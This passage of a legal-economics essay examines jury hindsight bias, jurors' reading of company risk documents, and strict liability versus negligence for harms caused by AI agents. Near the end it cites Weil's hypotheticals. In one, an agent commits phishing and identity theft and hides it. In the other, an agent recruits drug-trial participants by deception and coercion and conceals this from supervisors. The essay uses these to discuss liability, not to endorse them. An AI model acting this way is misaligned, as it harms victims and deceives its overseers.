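An accident is also evidence of the agent's true failure rate, but weaker evidence than jurors might think. With the approval step in place, about one in five unauthorised deletions gets through, and one in 20 of those causes a lasting loss, so only about one in 100 of all unauthorised deletions ends in a loss. If jurors know about the loss but not about the agent's other mistakes, a year of 100,000 tasks therefore provides about as much evidence as 1,000 tests would. Adding the loss to the two deletions in the original 10,000 tests gives 3 in 11,000, or 2.7 per 10,000. This is about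 a third higher than the original estimate, but well below the 5 per 10,000 at which the second review becomes worth its cost.

Lempert points out that estimates made after an accident are often more accurate. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, for example, showed how dangerous it was to launch in cold weather. Anyone deciding how careful to be in future should use the new estimate. The invented company should therefore reassess whether it needs the second review, but courts in negligence cases judge last year's managers by what they knew or should have known then.

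### Are judges any better?

Hastie and Viscusi thought judges should take over decisions about punitive damages. They gave the railway case to 95 American state judges. When the case was set before the accident, 15% decided against the railway, compared with 25% when it was set afterwards. The difference could have been due to chance, although they expected it to be significant in a larger sample.

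The judges' estimates of the risk, however, rose from 20% to 36%, an increase of 80%, while the mock jurors' estimates rose from 37% to 56%, an increase of 51%. Lempert concludes that the judges were no less prone to hindsight bias than the jurors, but had started out more favourable to the railway. The judges were also about to attend a programme in law and economics, which may attract judges who sympathise with business.

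A later experiment found hindsight bias in judges more directly. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises the experiment, in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case in 2016. Judges who knew the outcome thought it had been more foreseeable, which led them to find negligence more often. The judges were fairly young, with one to eight years of trial experience, so the result may not hold for senior ones. It still suggests that deciding negligence claims without a jury, as Germany and Singapore do, won't remove the bias.

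Knowing the outcome did not significantly change the judges' ratings of how foreseeable harm in general had been. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect the two groups understood this question differently. But if the result holds up, it would be another reason to describe risks in general terms, as a lawyer for the car rental firms would in the PocketOS case.

### What might reduce the bias

The simplest remedy for hindsight bias is an instruction from the judge, but there is little evidence that it works. Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge tell their third group that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of ways the event might have happened differently. Of these 25 students, 14 (56%) held the city liable, almost the same share as without the warning. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff told people about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, also without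 success.

Showing people another ending seems to work better. Kneer and Skoczen gave some participants both endings of the flood story and then told them which one had happened. The outcome's effect on perceived negligence fell from 0.60 standard deviations to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. Its effects on blame and punishment also shrank but remained significant.

This is harder to do in court. With the approval step in place, the invented company had about an 82% chance of avoiding a serious loss for a year. Its lawyer could ask jurors to imagine such a year, in which the second review would have looked like a waste of $250,000. But the defence lawyer made much the same argument to the warned students in Kamin and Rachlinski's study, and it didn't help. Jurors may need to produce the reasons themselves. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that makes them write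 down how events could have gone differently.

Knowing the outcome also had less effect in another of Kneer and Skoczen's experiments, where participants learned that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. The two groups then gave similar estimates of the risk, and their judgments of negligence no longer differed significantly. People who read about the deaths still blamed the farmer more and wanted more punishment, which is consistent with outcome bias.

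This is encouraging for companies that test their agents, because a measured failure rate gives an expert something to work from. Lempert suggested that a well-established rate might protect jurors from hindsight, and gave the example of a vaccine that doctors have given 20 million times. The invented company's two failures in 10,000 tests are much weaker evidence. A real jury would also hear the customer's expert, who might emphasise the upper limit of 7.2 per 10,000. Kneer and Skoczen warn that expert figures are so influential that courts need to be very careful about who they allow to present them.

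Judges can also hold separate trials on liability and damages. Peters describes a study of mock trials in which plaintiffs won less often when jurors decided liability before hearing about damages, although those who won received more. In the invented case, separate trials would keep the first jury from hearing that the customer had lost $1 million, but the jury would still know that the agent had deleted something. It would also need some idea of how much such deletions usually cost, because the Carroll Towing formula includes the size of the loss.

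It may be possible to hide the accident from an expert witness. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving the expert only the information the defendant had at the time. An outside engineer could read the invented company's test report without knowing about the customer's loss, and say whether the second review seemed necessary. This wouldn't work for a case as widely reported as PocketOS.

Some scholars would change the legal standard instead. Rachlinski has proposed relying on customs established before the accident, so that jurors would compare the company with its competitors rather than estimate a probability. Hastie and Viscusi were reluctant to recommend this without more evidence, because hindsight might also distort jurors' views of what counts as a reasonable standard. The approach would also be hard to apply to AI agents, because the industry has few settled customs.

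Courts already give company directors strong protection from hindsight. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts generally don't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Peters notes that the psychologist Hal Arkes and the law professor Cindy Schipani considered using a similar standard in tort cases but recommended separate trials instead.

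The business judgment rule would be a poor fit for accidents involving AI agents. Shareholders choose to invest and can spread their money across many companies, but a stranger whose data an agent deletes never agreed to the risk. The rule would also protect too many decisions. A manager who honestly but wrongly thought the $300,000 approval step wasn't worth the money would be as safe from liability as one who rightly left out the second review.

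Peters warns against adopting reforms that favour defendants before researchers know more about how real juries behave. Jurors' suspicion of plaintiffs' motives and the difficulty of bringing a claim, among other things, already help defendants, so removing only the bias that helps plaintiffs could make overall results less accurate. That is a good argument against cutting back liability in general, but it doesn't help a careful company whose jury has overestimated the risk. Verdict forms and blind expert reports are less likely to make results less accurate, because a jury could still find the company negligent if it had left out a precaution plainly worth its cost.

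## How jurors read a defendant's own risk documents

The closest evidence on whether a company's risk records persuade jurors that it took care comes from cars and auditing. Car makers have written memos weighing the cost of safety features against the deaths they would prevent, and plaintiffs have used those memos in court. Auditors record what they tested and why, and investors use those records against them when an audit misses something.

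### Car makers that put a price on safety

A speeding drunk driver hit Patricia Anderson's 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the fire severely burned her, her four children and a family friend. When they sued General Motors, their lawyers relied on a 1973 memo in which an engineer, Edward Ivey, valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The Los Angeles jury awarded the six victims $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages in 1999.

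Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, points out that the memo badly undervalued the lives at stake. At $7 million per life, a typical estimate among economists at the time of the trial, moving the tank would have been worth about $77 a car. We therefore can't tell from the verdict whether jurors punish companies for weighing costs against lives or only for doing the calculation badly.

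*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) reports an experiment in which 489 people eligible for jury service considered a case about a car whose faulty electrical system had caused fatal burns. In most versions, a safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten deaths, at $4 million per life. Participants learned that the victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensation. They then read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award any.

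Each participant read only one version. In the first, the company had done no analysis and thought the risk was insignificant. In others, it had compared the cost of the safer design with the value of the lives it would save, valuing each life at either $800,000, the typical court award, or $3 million, the federal car safety regulator's figure. The safer design cost more than the value of those lives at either figure, so under the Carroll Towing formula the company was not even negligent. The table also includes two versions from a later experiment.

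| What the company did | Share awarding punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Engineer's analysis that the company ignored (2002) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis explained as part of wider safety work (2002) | 76% | $1 million |

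A sound analysis therefore did not protect the company, and valuing life more highly led to larger awards. Viscusi suggests that the company's figure acted as an anchor, a starting number that pulls later estimates towards it. Jurors who wanted the company to care more about safety felt they had to go above $3 million rather than $800,000.

Viscusi also blamed hindsight, which the psychologist Robert MacCoun questions in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*. He accepts the results for the sake of argument but notes that everyone in the experiment knew about the deaths, so that knowledge can't explain why awards differed between versions. The versions differed only in the company's reason for not spending the money. Nor did Viscusi show that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that jurors and risk analysts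 may have different values. If so, a verdict form designed to reduce hindsight bias won't help a company when jurors object to its reasoning.

Jurors may also find it hard to decide what kind of wrong they are judging. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, observes that people usually blame those who cause harm knowingly much more than those who cause it by accident. A company that sells millions of products does both, because each injury is an accident but the company knows that some will happen. After an earlier trial over GM's fuel tanks, jurors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew". The hypothetical company's test report would invite the same reaction, because anyone could use it to calculate that the agent will delete data about 20 times a year.

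### How far to trust the car experiments

Viscusi's results are weaker than the medians suggest. Feigenson reports that awards were about one and a half times as high when the company had done an analysis, measured by the geometric mean, an average that a few huge awards affect less. That difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. On the same measure, using the higher value of life raised awards by only 20%. Viscusi's accounts are also inconsistent about whether analyses led people to award punitive damages more often. They did according to the abstract of the 2000 paper's discussion version, but made no difference according to the 2015 summary.

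The story may have reminded participants of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car known for burn deaths and for an internal study comparing the cost of a safety change with the value of lives. Feigenson suspects that some of them punished the fictional company for resembling Ford. A database company would be less likely to remind jurors of the Pinto, although the phrase "cut for launch" might have a similar effect.

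Participants also learned that the company had changed its design after the case, a fact that Rule 407 would normally bar as proof of fault in a federal trial. The experiment belongs to a wider body of jury research, most of it paid for by Exxon. *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) criticises that research for using very short cases that left out the defendant's arguments. Real juries are less eager to punish. Feigenson cites a study of verdicts in 74 counties, where juries awarded punitive damages in 8.6% of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won. Many of those cases gave jurors no reason to consider punishment, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the experiment's 85% is still not a forecast of how often real juries would punish.

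The follow-up experiment in Viscusi (2002), published in *Punitive Damages*, is more useful to a company deciding what to write. It tested two new versions of the case with 206 people. In one, a staff engineer had analysed the safer design, but the company said it never used the analysis. In the other, the company explained that similar analyses had led it to strengthen doors and add stability controls, and that it had rejected the safer design in favour of other changes that might save more lives at less cost.

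With about a hundred people in each group, the gap between 89% for the ignored analysis and 76% for the explained one is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between that 76% and the 85% for no analysis in the first experiment could well be. The explanation therefore seems to have removed most of the penalty for doing an analysis, but it did not clearly leave the company better off than if it had done none.

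People may punish a justified decision even without a memo. In another of Viscusi's experiments, described by Feigenson, an airline declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door when the expected loss was $1,500. Overall, 84% of participants awarded punitive damages, with a range of 74% to 78% when the accident destroyed only property and 95% to 96% when it killed people. About 30% of some 90 judges also awarded them, and Viscusi concludes in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that judges make fewer such errors. But 69% of the judges who read about an accident with 290 deaths favored punitive damages, so perhaps they too doubted that saving $500 was a good enough reason to skip the repair.

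The airline's repair and the safer car design each cost only about a third more than they were worth. The hypothetical company's second review would cost two and a half times what it saved, so skipping it is easier to defend.

### Auditors who looked and missed

Accounting researchers have studied how jurors judge auditors' work, which resembles red-teaming followed by a sign-off. An auditor tests a sample of a company's records and signs an opinion on whether its accounts are fair. If the accounts turn out to be false, investors may sue the auditor for not noticing.

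In Andrew Reffett's 2010 experiment, people were more likely to hold auditors liable for missing a fraud if the auditors had identified and investigated that fraud risk than if they had never investigated it. An auditor who investigated the right risk seems to have come close to finding the fraud, so it is easy to imagine them catching it. Jurors could take a similar view of a red team that found two deletions.

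Written records can have a similar effect. *The Impact of Audit Evidence Documentation on Jurors' Negligence Verdicts* (Backof, 2015) tested two kinds. The first showed that the auditors had considered other ways of accounting for an item that was later found to be misstated. This made jurors more likely to find the auditors negligent, because the misstatement seemed more foreseeable. The second linked each risk the auditors had identified to the work they did to address it. When the file contained both kinds, jurors awarded lower damages because they thought the auditors had otherwise followed professional standards more closely.

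The second kind of record reduced what the auditors had to pay, but Backof does not report that it reversed the effect on negligence verdicts. For the invented company, a note that reads "we considered requiring approval" would be a record of the first kind, while a table listing each failed test, the engineers' change and the retest result would be one of the second. The company should therefore be wary of keeping a list of rejected options without a record of what it did instead.

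Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, varied the quality of an audit and the severity of the harm that followed. People judged the better audit more favourably when the harm was moderate, but when it was severe they demanded a higher standard of care and judged good and poor audits equally harshly. A company that tested its agent well may therefore get credit for that testing if a customer loses a day's bookings, but not if the customer goes out of business.

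Jurors have to decide for themselves how much care was enough. The dissertation *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases* treats this unclear standard as a source of bias in addition to hindsight. Maksymov and Nelson (2017) examined it in four experiments in *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence*. In the first, they varied how large a sample the auditors had tested. A larger sample made jurors less likely to find negligence, but it also led them to think that a reasonable auditor would have tested more, which partly offset the first effect. They found the same pattern when they varied the size of the correction that the auditor had demanded from the client.

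If jurors assumed that a reasonable company would run twice as many tests as the defendant, any defendant would fall short, whether it ran 1,000 tests or 10,000. Real jurors aren't that unreasonable, but the example shows why a company needs a benchmark from outside its own file. In the running example, the company could use the figure of about 3,500 tests, the number needed for an even chance of seeing a deletion, because it doesn't depend on how many tests the company ran.

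A precise professional standard might also protect a defendant. Kathryn Kadous and Molly Mercer tested with 749 mock jurors whether precise accounting rules could act as a safe harbour for auditors. Their results suggest that complying with a precise rule gives some protection. General advice to "test for misuse of tools" would probably protect a developer less than a rule stating how many tests to run and which actions to block, because jurors could still decide that a company following the general advice should have tested more.

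### Does writing the work down help?

Research on American audit rules gives a reason to be cautious about concluding from the studies so far that a company should test thoroughly and write down as little as possible. In 2004 the regulator that oversees auditors adopted Auditing Standard No. 3, which requires them to document evidence that conflicts with their conclusions and how they dealt with it. The regulator hoped that better records would reduce auditors' exposure to lawsuits.

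In *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality*, McNellis, Sweeney and Dalton (2021) asked law students, standing in for legal professionals, to judge an audit. They varied whether the auditors had investigated conflicting evidence, whether they had documented that work and whether a rule required the documentation. When no rule required it, the students rated the audit higher and held the auditors less responsible if the auditors had investigated, but documenting the work made no significant difference. When a rule did require it, investigating helped the auditors only if they had documented it.

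An earlier dissertation, McNellis (2011), *The Impact of Inconsistent Evidence Documentation on Third-Party Perceptions of Audit Quality*, also used law students and found more mixed results. Documentation made the audit look better, which in turn was associated with less blame, but documentation had no direct effect on how responsible people thought the auditors were. Investigating the conflicting evidence reduced damages the most. The stricter standard also made audits look worse overall, presumably because it led readers to expect more. The two reports may not be independent evidence, since they have the same lead author and a very similar design.

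These findings can be reconciled with Backof's. Auditors who list other ways of treating an item show that they foresaw the problem, while those who record an investigation show that they acted on it. Law students may also read a file more patiently than jurors do. Few laws require deployers of AI agents to record their tests, so a company that can prove by other means that it fixed a problem may lose little by having few records. If Congress or a state required such records, jurors might discount even good work that lacked them.

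Proving the work by other means is hard in practice, however. Participants in the experiments were told what the auditors had done, but the invented company would have to persuade jurors that an engineer remembers a test from three years earlier, while the customer's lawyer asks why nobody wrote it down.

Jurors also rely on lawyers and experts to explain the file. Gies College of Business (2024) describes research on lawyers in audit cases. Plaintiffs' lawyers preferred jurors to focus on simple, non-technical points such as "The auditor should have caught it", while the defence has to get jurors to think harder about technical evidence. Mark Peecher, an accounting professor, warns in the same source that strong audits won't necessarily reduce the effects of some of these tactics. In an AI case, the plaintiff's lawyer could say "they knew it deleted data and sold it anyway" in a few seconds,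 but the defence lawyer would need much longer to explain why an approval step was enough without a second review.

An expert appointed by the court could make the explanation more credible, but an expert who finds the defendant negligent could cancel much of the benefit of good risk documents. In *The effects of independent expert recommendations on juror judgments of auditor negligence*, Grenier, Lowe and colleagues (2015) found that jurors moved towards the expert's conclusion if they thought the expert credible. Whether the auditors had brought in a specialist affected jurors' judgments when the expert cleared the auditors, but not when the expert considered them negligent.

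### Three files for the same loss

Suppose three versions of the invented company each face a customer who lost $1 million because the agent deleted a database. The predictions below are inferences from the research on cars and auditors, not from studies of AI agents.

The first company never tested for unauthorised deletions and sold the agent without an approval step. The second ran 10,000 tests, saw two unauthorised deletions and calculated that an approval step was worth its cost, but marked it "cut for launch". The third ran the same tests and changed the database to block every deletion a person hadn't approved. It then repeated the failed tasks and recorded why a second review was not worth its cost. Its customer suffered a loss because somebody approved a deletion without noticing the mistake.

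| File | Result under the Carroll Towing formula | Likely effect on jurors |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Negligent, if a reasonable company would have tested | A finding of negligence is likely, but knowledge of the risk is harder to prove |
| Finding with no action | Negligent | The worst file on both negligence and punitive damages |
| Finding, fix and reasoned decision | Not negligent | The best chance on both, though some jurors may object to the reasoning |

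The second file would almost certainly fare worst with jurors. It shows that the company knew of the risk, which angered jurors in the GM cases, and rejected a precaution that was plainly worth its cost, so the company could not rely on its own analysis as a defense. Backof's result suggests that the rejected approval step would make the loss look more foreseeable, and Reffett's suggests that jurors would think the company had come close to preventing it. In Viscusi's follow-up, the median award against a company that ignored its analysis was three times the median in the first experiment against a company that had done none.

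The first company may still have been unwise not to test. In Viscusi's experiment, the company that did no analysis had one of the best safety records in its class and honestly thought the risk was small. A developer that never checked whether its agent deletes data would look much worse, particularly if the customer's expert explained how likely testing was to reveal the problem. The first company's advantage over the second is probably greatest on punitive damages, because its managers had no test result to ignore.

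It is harder to predict how much better the third company would do than the first. The law clearly favours the third company, and the audit studies suggest that jurors give credit for acting on a finding. But in Viscusi's experiments, explaining the analysis reduced the share of participants who awarded punitive damages only from 85% to 76%, and the median award was the same. Kadous's results suggest that even this advantage might disappear if the loss were severe enough. However, both of Viscusi's companies had declined the only precaution at issue, while the third company installed the more valuable of its two. I expect jurors would notice that difference, but these studies don't measure how much it would matter.

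All these comparisons also start after the loss has happened. The agent causes about one serious loss a year without an approval step and about one every five years with it, so the third company would face far fewer juries. Experiments about a single trial do not count the claims that a precaution prevented.

The riskiest page in the third file is probably the one explaining why the company left out the second review. If the only reason given is that the review would cost more than the data was worth, the page will sound like the Ivey memo. The follow-up experiment suggests also recording how the company spent the money instead. For example, if the company bought separate backups that prevented more losses than the review would have, it should record that, with figures.

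Viscusi would go further and change what jurors can hear. If a company's analysis followed the government's methods and showed that a precaution wasn't worth its cost, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. The rule would not protect an analysis showing that the precaution was worthwhile if the company then left the precaution out. It would protect the third company's page on the second review, but jurors could still see "cut for launch". The rule would also require an accepted method for valuing lost data, which may be worth far more to a customer than it costs to restore.

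### What an experiment on AI agents would have to vary

Jurors might judge an AI developer differently from a car maker or an auditor. They could be less forgiving of a developer than of an auditor, because the developer built the agent that caused the harm, while the auditor failed to catch someone else's mistake or fraud. But they may be more willing to accept a developer putting a monetary value on lost data than a car maker putting one on a human life.

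The more a company red-teams an agent, the more failures it is likely to record. Jurors who focus on the number of failures might think a company that found 20 deletions in 100,000 tests was more careless than one that found two in 10,000, although the failure rate is the same. An experiment could show each version to different participants and test whether the extra testing helped or hurt the company.

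Researchers would mainly compare the three files, keeping the agent, the accident and the customer's loss the same. They would also need to vary whether a law required the company to keep records and how serious the harm was, since Kadous found that serious harm can remove the credit for good work. One group should judge the precautions before any accident, to separate the effect of the file from that of hindsight.

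Participants should hear the defence's case as well as the plaintiff's, and discuss the evidence before deciding. The researchers should ask them separately about foreseeability, negligence, compensation and punitive damages. If Backof's study had recorded only negligence verdicts, it would have missed that some records reduced damages.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Each version would need about 300 people making individual decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of punitive awards from 85% to 76%. Testing three files at two levels of harm would take about 1,800 people. If participants deliberated in groups, the researchers would need many more, because each group of twelve would provide only one verdict.

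## When liability makes paperwork cheaper than safety

A company decides what to spend on precautions and documents long before any jury reads its file. If it cares only about money, it will choose whatever gives it the lowest total cost, which may not be the safest option. Its yearly cost is

precautions + documents + (N × L × q)

N is the expected number of losses a year, L is the size of each loss, and q is the chance that the company has to pay for a loss. Precautions lower N and may also lower q, because juries are less likely to blame a careful company. *Defensive paperwork* lowers q without lowering N.

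In the running example, L is $1 million, and N is 1 without an approval step and 0.2 with one. Suppose the company could instead spend $50,000 on paperwork, such as a certificate for its management system and a risk assessment that lawyers have edited. The values of q in this table are invented. The cost to society is the company's spending plus the expected losses, whoever bears them.

| Choice | Spending | q | Expected liability | Company's total | Cost to society |
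|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Human approval only | $300,000 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Paperwork only | $50,000 | 0.3 | $300,000 | $350,000 | $1,050,000 |

The company would choose paperwork, even though paperwork costs society more than twice as much as approval and more than doing nothing. Adding approval wouldn't save the company money, because the two together cost $350,000. Even if they reduced q to zero, that would only match the company's total cost with paperwork alone.

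Paperwork alone is cheaper if q is 0.3, but approval becomes cheaper if q under paperwork rises above 0.35. That could easily happen, because a file that shows the company rejecting a worthwhile precaution would probably raise q. To keep q at 0.3, the paperwork would have to avoid showing that the company knew the precaution was worthwhile, so this kind of liability gives companies a reason to keep documents vague. Punitive damages could also change the ranking, since a 5% yearly chance of a $1 million award would make paperwork as expensive as approval.

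Courts could also change the company's choice by treating careful companies better. If paperwork still lowered q to 0.3, an approval step would become cheaper than paperwork once it lowered q below 0.25. Jurors therefore need to recognise real precautions as well as empty paperwork.

Under strict liability, q is 1 whatever the company writes down. Approval is then the cheapest option, costing the company $500,000, compared with $1 million for doing nothing and $1.05 million for paperwork. In practice, q is lower because some victims never sue, but if documents can't change q, approval is still cheaper than doing nothing whenever q is above 0.375. The draft CLAIM Act would push developers in this direction, because reasonable care would not be a defence.

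A perfectly accurate negligence rule would also lead the company to add the approval step. The company would pay for every loss if it left the step out and for none if it added it, so approval would cost $300,000 and paperwork alone $1.05 million. The two rules would differ only in who bears the remaining $200,000 a year. Paperwork becomes attractive under negligence because real courts make mistakes, and documents can influence those mistakes.

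### Too little care and too much

Calfee and Craswell analyzed how a company behaves when it can't be sure how much care a court will require, in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). This uncertainty has two opposite effects. A careless company may escape liability, so it gets only part of the benefit of preventing harm and tends to take too little care. But each extra precaution also lowers its chance of having to pay for the whole loss, which encourages it to take too much care.

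Let x be the riskiness of the company's conduct, L(x) the expected harm and F(x) the chance that a court holds the company liable. At x*, the level of risk that is best for society, the company will want to be even more careful if

F′(x*) × L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*)

The left side is what the company gains from a lower chance of liability when it reduces the risk slightly. The right side is the part of the resulting reduction in harm that benefits others.

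The company in the running example could make both mistakes. With approval in place and q at 0.5, it expects to pay half of the remaining $200,000 in losses. Suppose automatic backups would cost $80,000 and prevent $100,000 of losses, but jurors would ignore them. The company would save only $50,000 in liability, so it wouldn't buy them. Suppose also that a well-known firm offers to audit the approval step for $60,000. The audit would prevent only $20,000 of losses, but would impress jurors enough to lower q to 0.2. The company would buy the audit because its expected liability would fall by $64,000, from $100,000 to $36,000, even though only $10,000 of that saving would come from preventing losses.

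In Calfee and Craswell's model, a company can reduce its chance of liability only by making its conduct safer, so its efforts to avoid liability are at least somewhat useful. Paperwork can reduce that chance without making the conduct any safer, and the company's whole saving then comes from being less likely to be held liable.

Calfee and Craswell show that the problem remains even if courts are equally likely to demand too much and too little. In their simplest case, companies then take too much care unless the best level of care would remove nearly all the risk.

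The traditional remedy is to raise damages to make up for the cases in which a company escapes liability. If a company pays for half of the losses it should pay for, courts would double the damages. Calfee and Craswell find that this works only if the company pays just for the extra harm its carelessness caused. Negligent companies often pay for the whole loss, and then the right multiplier is smaller and can be below one. In the running example, raising damages by more than 25% would make approval cheaper than paperwork, but it would also make the wasteful $60,000 audit more attractive.

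### When hindsight turns negligence into strict liability

Hindsight bias can lead jurors to hold even a careful company liable. The effect on its precautions depends on how strong the bias is.

Suppose the company has the approval step and could add an automatic check that costs $150,000 and prevents $100,000 of the remaining $200,000 in losses. The check isn't worth its cost, but jurors who overestimate the risk by more than half will think it is. If they always find the company negligent without the check and never with it, the company will pay either $200,000 for losses or $150,000 for the check. It will buy the check, at a net loss to society of $50,000.

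With a stronger bias, jurors would hold the company liable even if it had the check. The company would then pay $250,000 with the check and $200,000 without it, so it would leave the check out. Negligence would have become strict liability, and the company would again take the right precautions. A moderate bias can therefore lead to more wasted precautions than an extreme one. The second review costs $250,000, more than all the losses that remain without it, so the company wouldn't buy it merely to avoid paying compensation.

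An extreme bias could still drive the agent off the market. Suppose the agent earns $400,000 a year before any spending on safety. Under an accurate negligence rule, the company pays $300,000 for approval and keeps $100,000. If it also has to pay for the remaining losses, its costs rise to $500,000, more than the agent earns, and it will withdraw the agent.

Withdrawing the agent may be the right result. If only the company benefits, society is spending $500,000 a year on something worth $400,000, and negligence law lets this continue because strangers bear $200,000 of the cost. Economists say that negligence law controls how carefully a company acts but not its *activity level*, or how much of the activity it carries out. But if customers and other people gain another $300,000 that the company can't charge for, withdrawing the agent costs society $200,000 a year. According to Viscusi (2012),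 *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, withdrawals do happen when liability costs are very high.

Strict liability can also make victims less careful, because a customer who is sure of compensation has less reason to keep backups. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* concludes that neither rule reliably leads both sides to take the right amount of care, even in theory. Courts can reduce this problem by awarding careless victims less compensation.

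### Whether the company will want to know

So far we have assumed that the company knows how often its agent fails. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) leaves insurance aside and shows that strict liability gives a company the right incentive to find out.

Suppose there is a one in five chance that an untested agent deletes data at the rate in the running example, and otherwise it never does. Without a test, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, and an approval step isn't worthwhile because it would cost $300,000 and prevent only $160,000 of that loss. A $50,000 test would show whether the agent deletes data. The company would then need the approval step only if it does, and the expected total cost, including the test, would fall to $150,000. A strictly liable company bears all these costs, so it will run the test.

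Under negligence, a company saves money by not testing if the court considers only what the company knew. A company that didn't test was reasonable to skip approval and pays nothing. A company that tests expects to pay $110,000, which is $50,000 for the test plus $60,000 for the one in five chance of having to add approval. American courts reduce the advantage of not testing by also asking what the company should have known.

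Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. The calculation above assumes that victims can prove what caused their loss whatever records the company keeps, but a developer can make proof harder. If it lets people download a model, the victims of a cyberattack may struggle to show that the attacker used that model. There may be logs if customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers. A strictly liable developer therefore has a reason to allow downloads, the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, it also has to consider that a jury might find that choice careless.

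Even under strict liability, test results can expose a developer to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals face a similar temptation not to test, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to check that AI developers are investigating risks properly, because liability alone may discourage developers from looking for them.

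### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, like the Trump administration, wants to rely heavily on liability to make AI safe, but Weil thinks current law is too weak.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, notes that developers create risks for strangers without paying for them. Governments can tax carbon emissions because it is fairly clear how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate change. Nobody can measure in advance how much risk one decision at an AI company adds, but victims can often trace the harm afterwards. Weil therefore prefers to charge companies when harm occurs. Legislators then don't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is.

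Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, prefers strict liability to negligence because courts usually ask narrow questions about care. In Weil's example, when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil likewise expects courts to ask AI companies only whether they used well-established safety techniques.

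If that is right, negligence gives a company little reason to invent better precautions. Suppose the hypothetical company could develop a new safeguard for $50,000 a year that would prevent half of the remaining $200,000 in annual losses. No competitor has anything similar, so a jury is unlikely to call the company careless for not inventing it. The safeguard would save the company $100,000 a year in damages under strict liability, but nothing under negligence if it expects juries to clear it anyway. This seems to me the best argument for strict liability in a field where the standard precautions are still poor.

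Weil also helped design a narrower proposal, Rhode Island Senate Bill 358. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this. The user had no reason to expect it, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have stopped it. Under the bill, the victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the agent intended or could have foreseen it. If they showed both, the developer would be liable however good its documents were.

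### Losses too large to collect

Strict liability only works if the company can pay. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate, because the developer would be bankrupt or there might be no working courts. Weil would therefore make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

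In Weil's example, an agent runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it recruits people by deception and coercion and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. If the jury also finds that deploying the agent created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages.

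Weil recognises that current law stands in the way, because the developer may not have been reckless and the award would be 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislators could change those rules.

The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. But that knowledge is also likely to cause hindsight bias. In the clinical trial case, raising the estimate from 0.2% to 0.4% would add another $2 billion to the damages.

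This approach also depends on smaller accidents happening first, and on companies not learning to prevent only those. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that liability might lead companies to eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophe. Like defensive paperwork, this would do little to reduce the larger risk, and it would cost more. Weil proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is connected to the larger risk, which would make the jury's task even harder.

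Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of insolvency makes negligence a better rule than strict liability. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and its model could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of disaster, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance. The comprehensive programme is best for society.

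Under strict liability, the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion in assets. Its total expected cost is $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one, so it chooses the basic one. Under negligence, a developer that satisfies the court keeps its assets. If the court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, choosing it costs the developer $50 million, which is less than its expected cost with the basic one.

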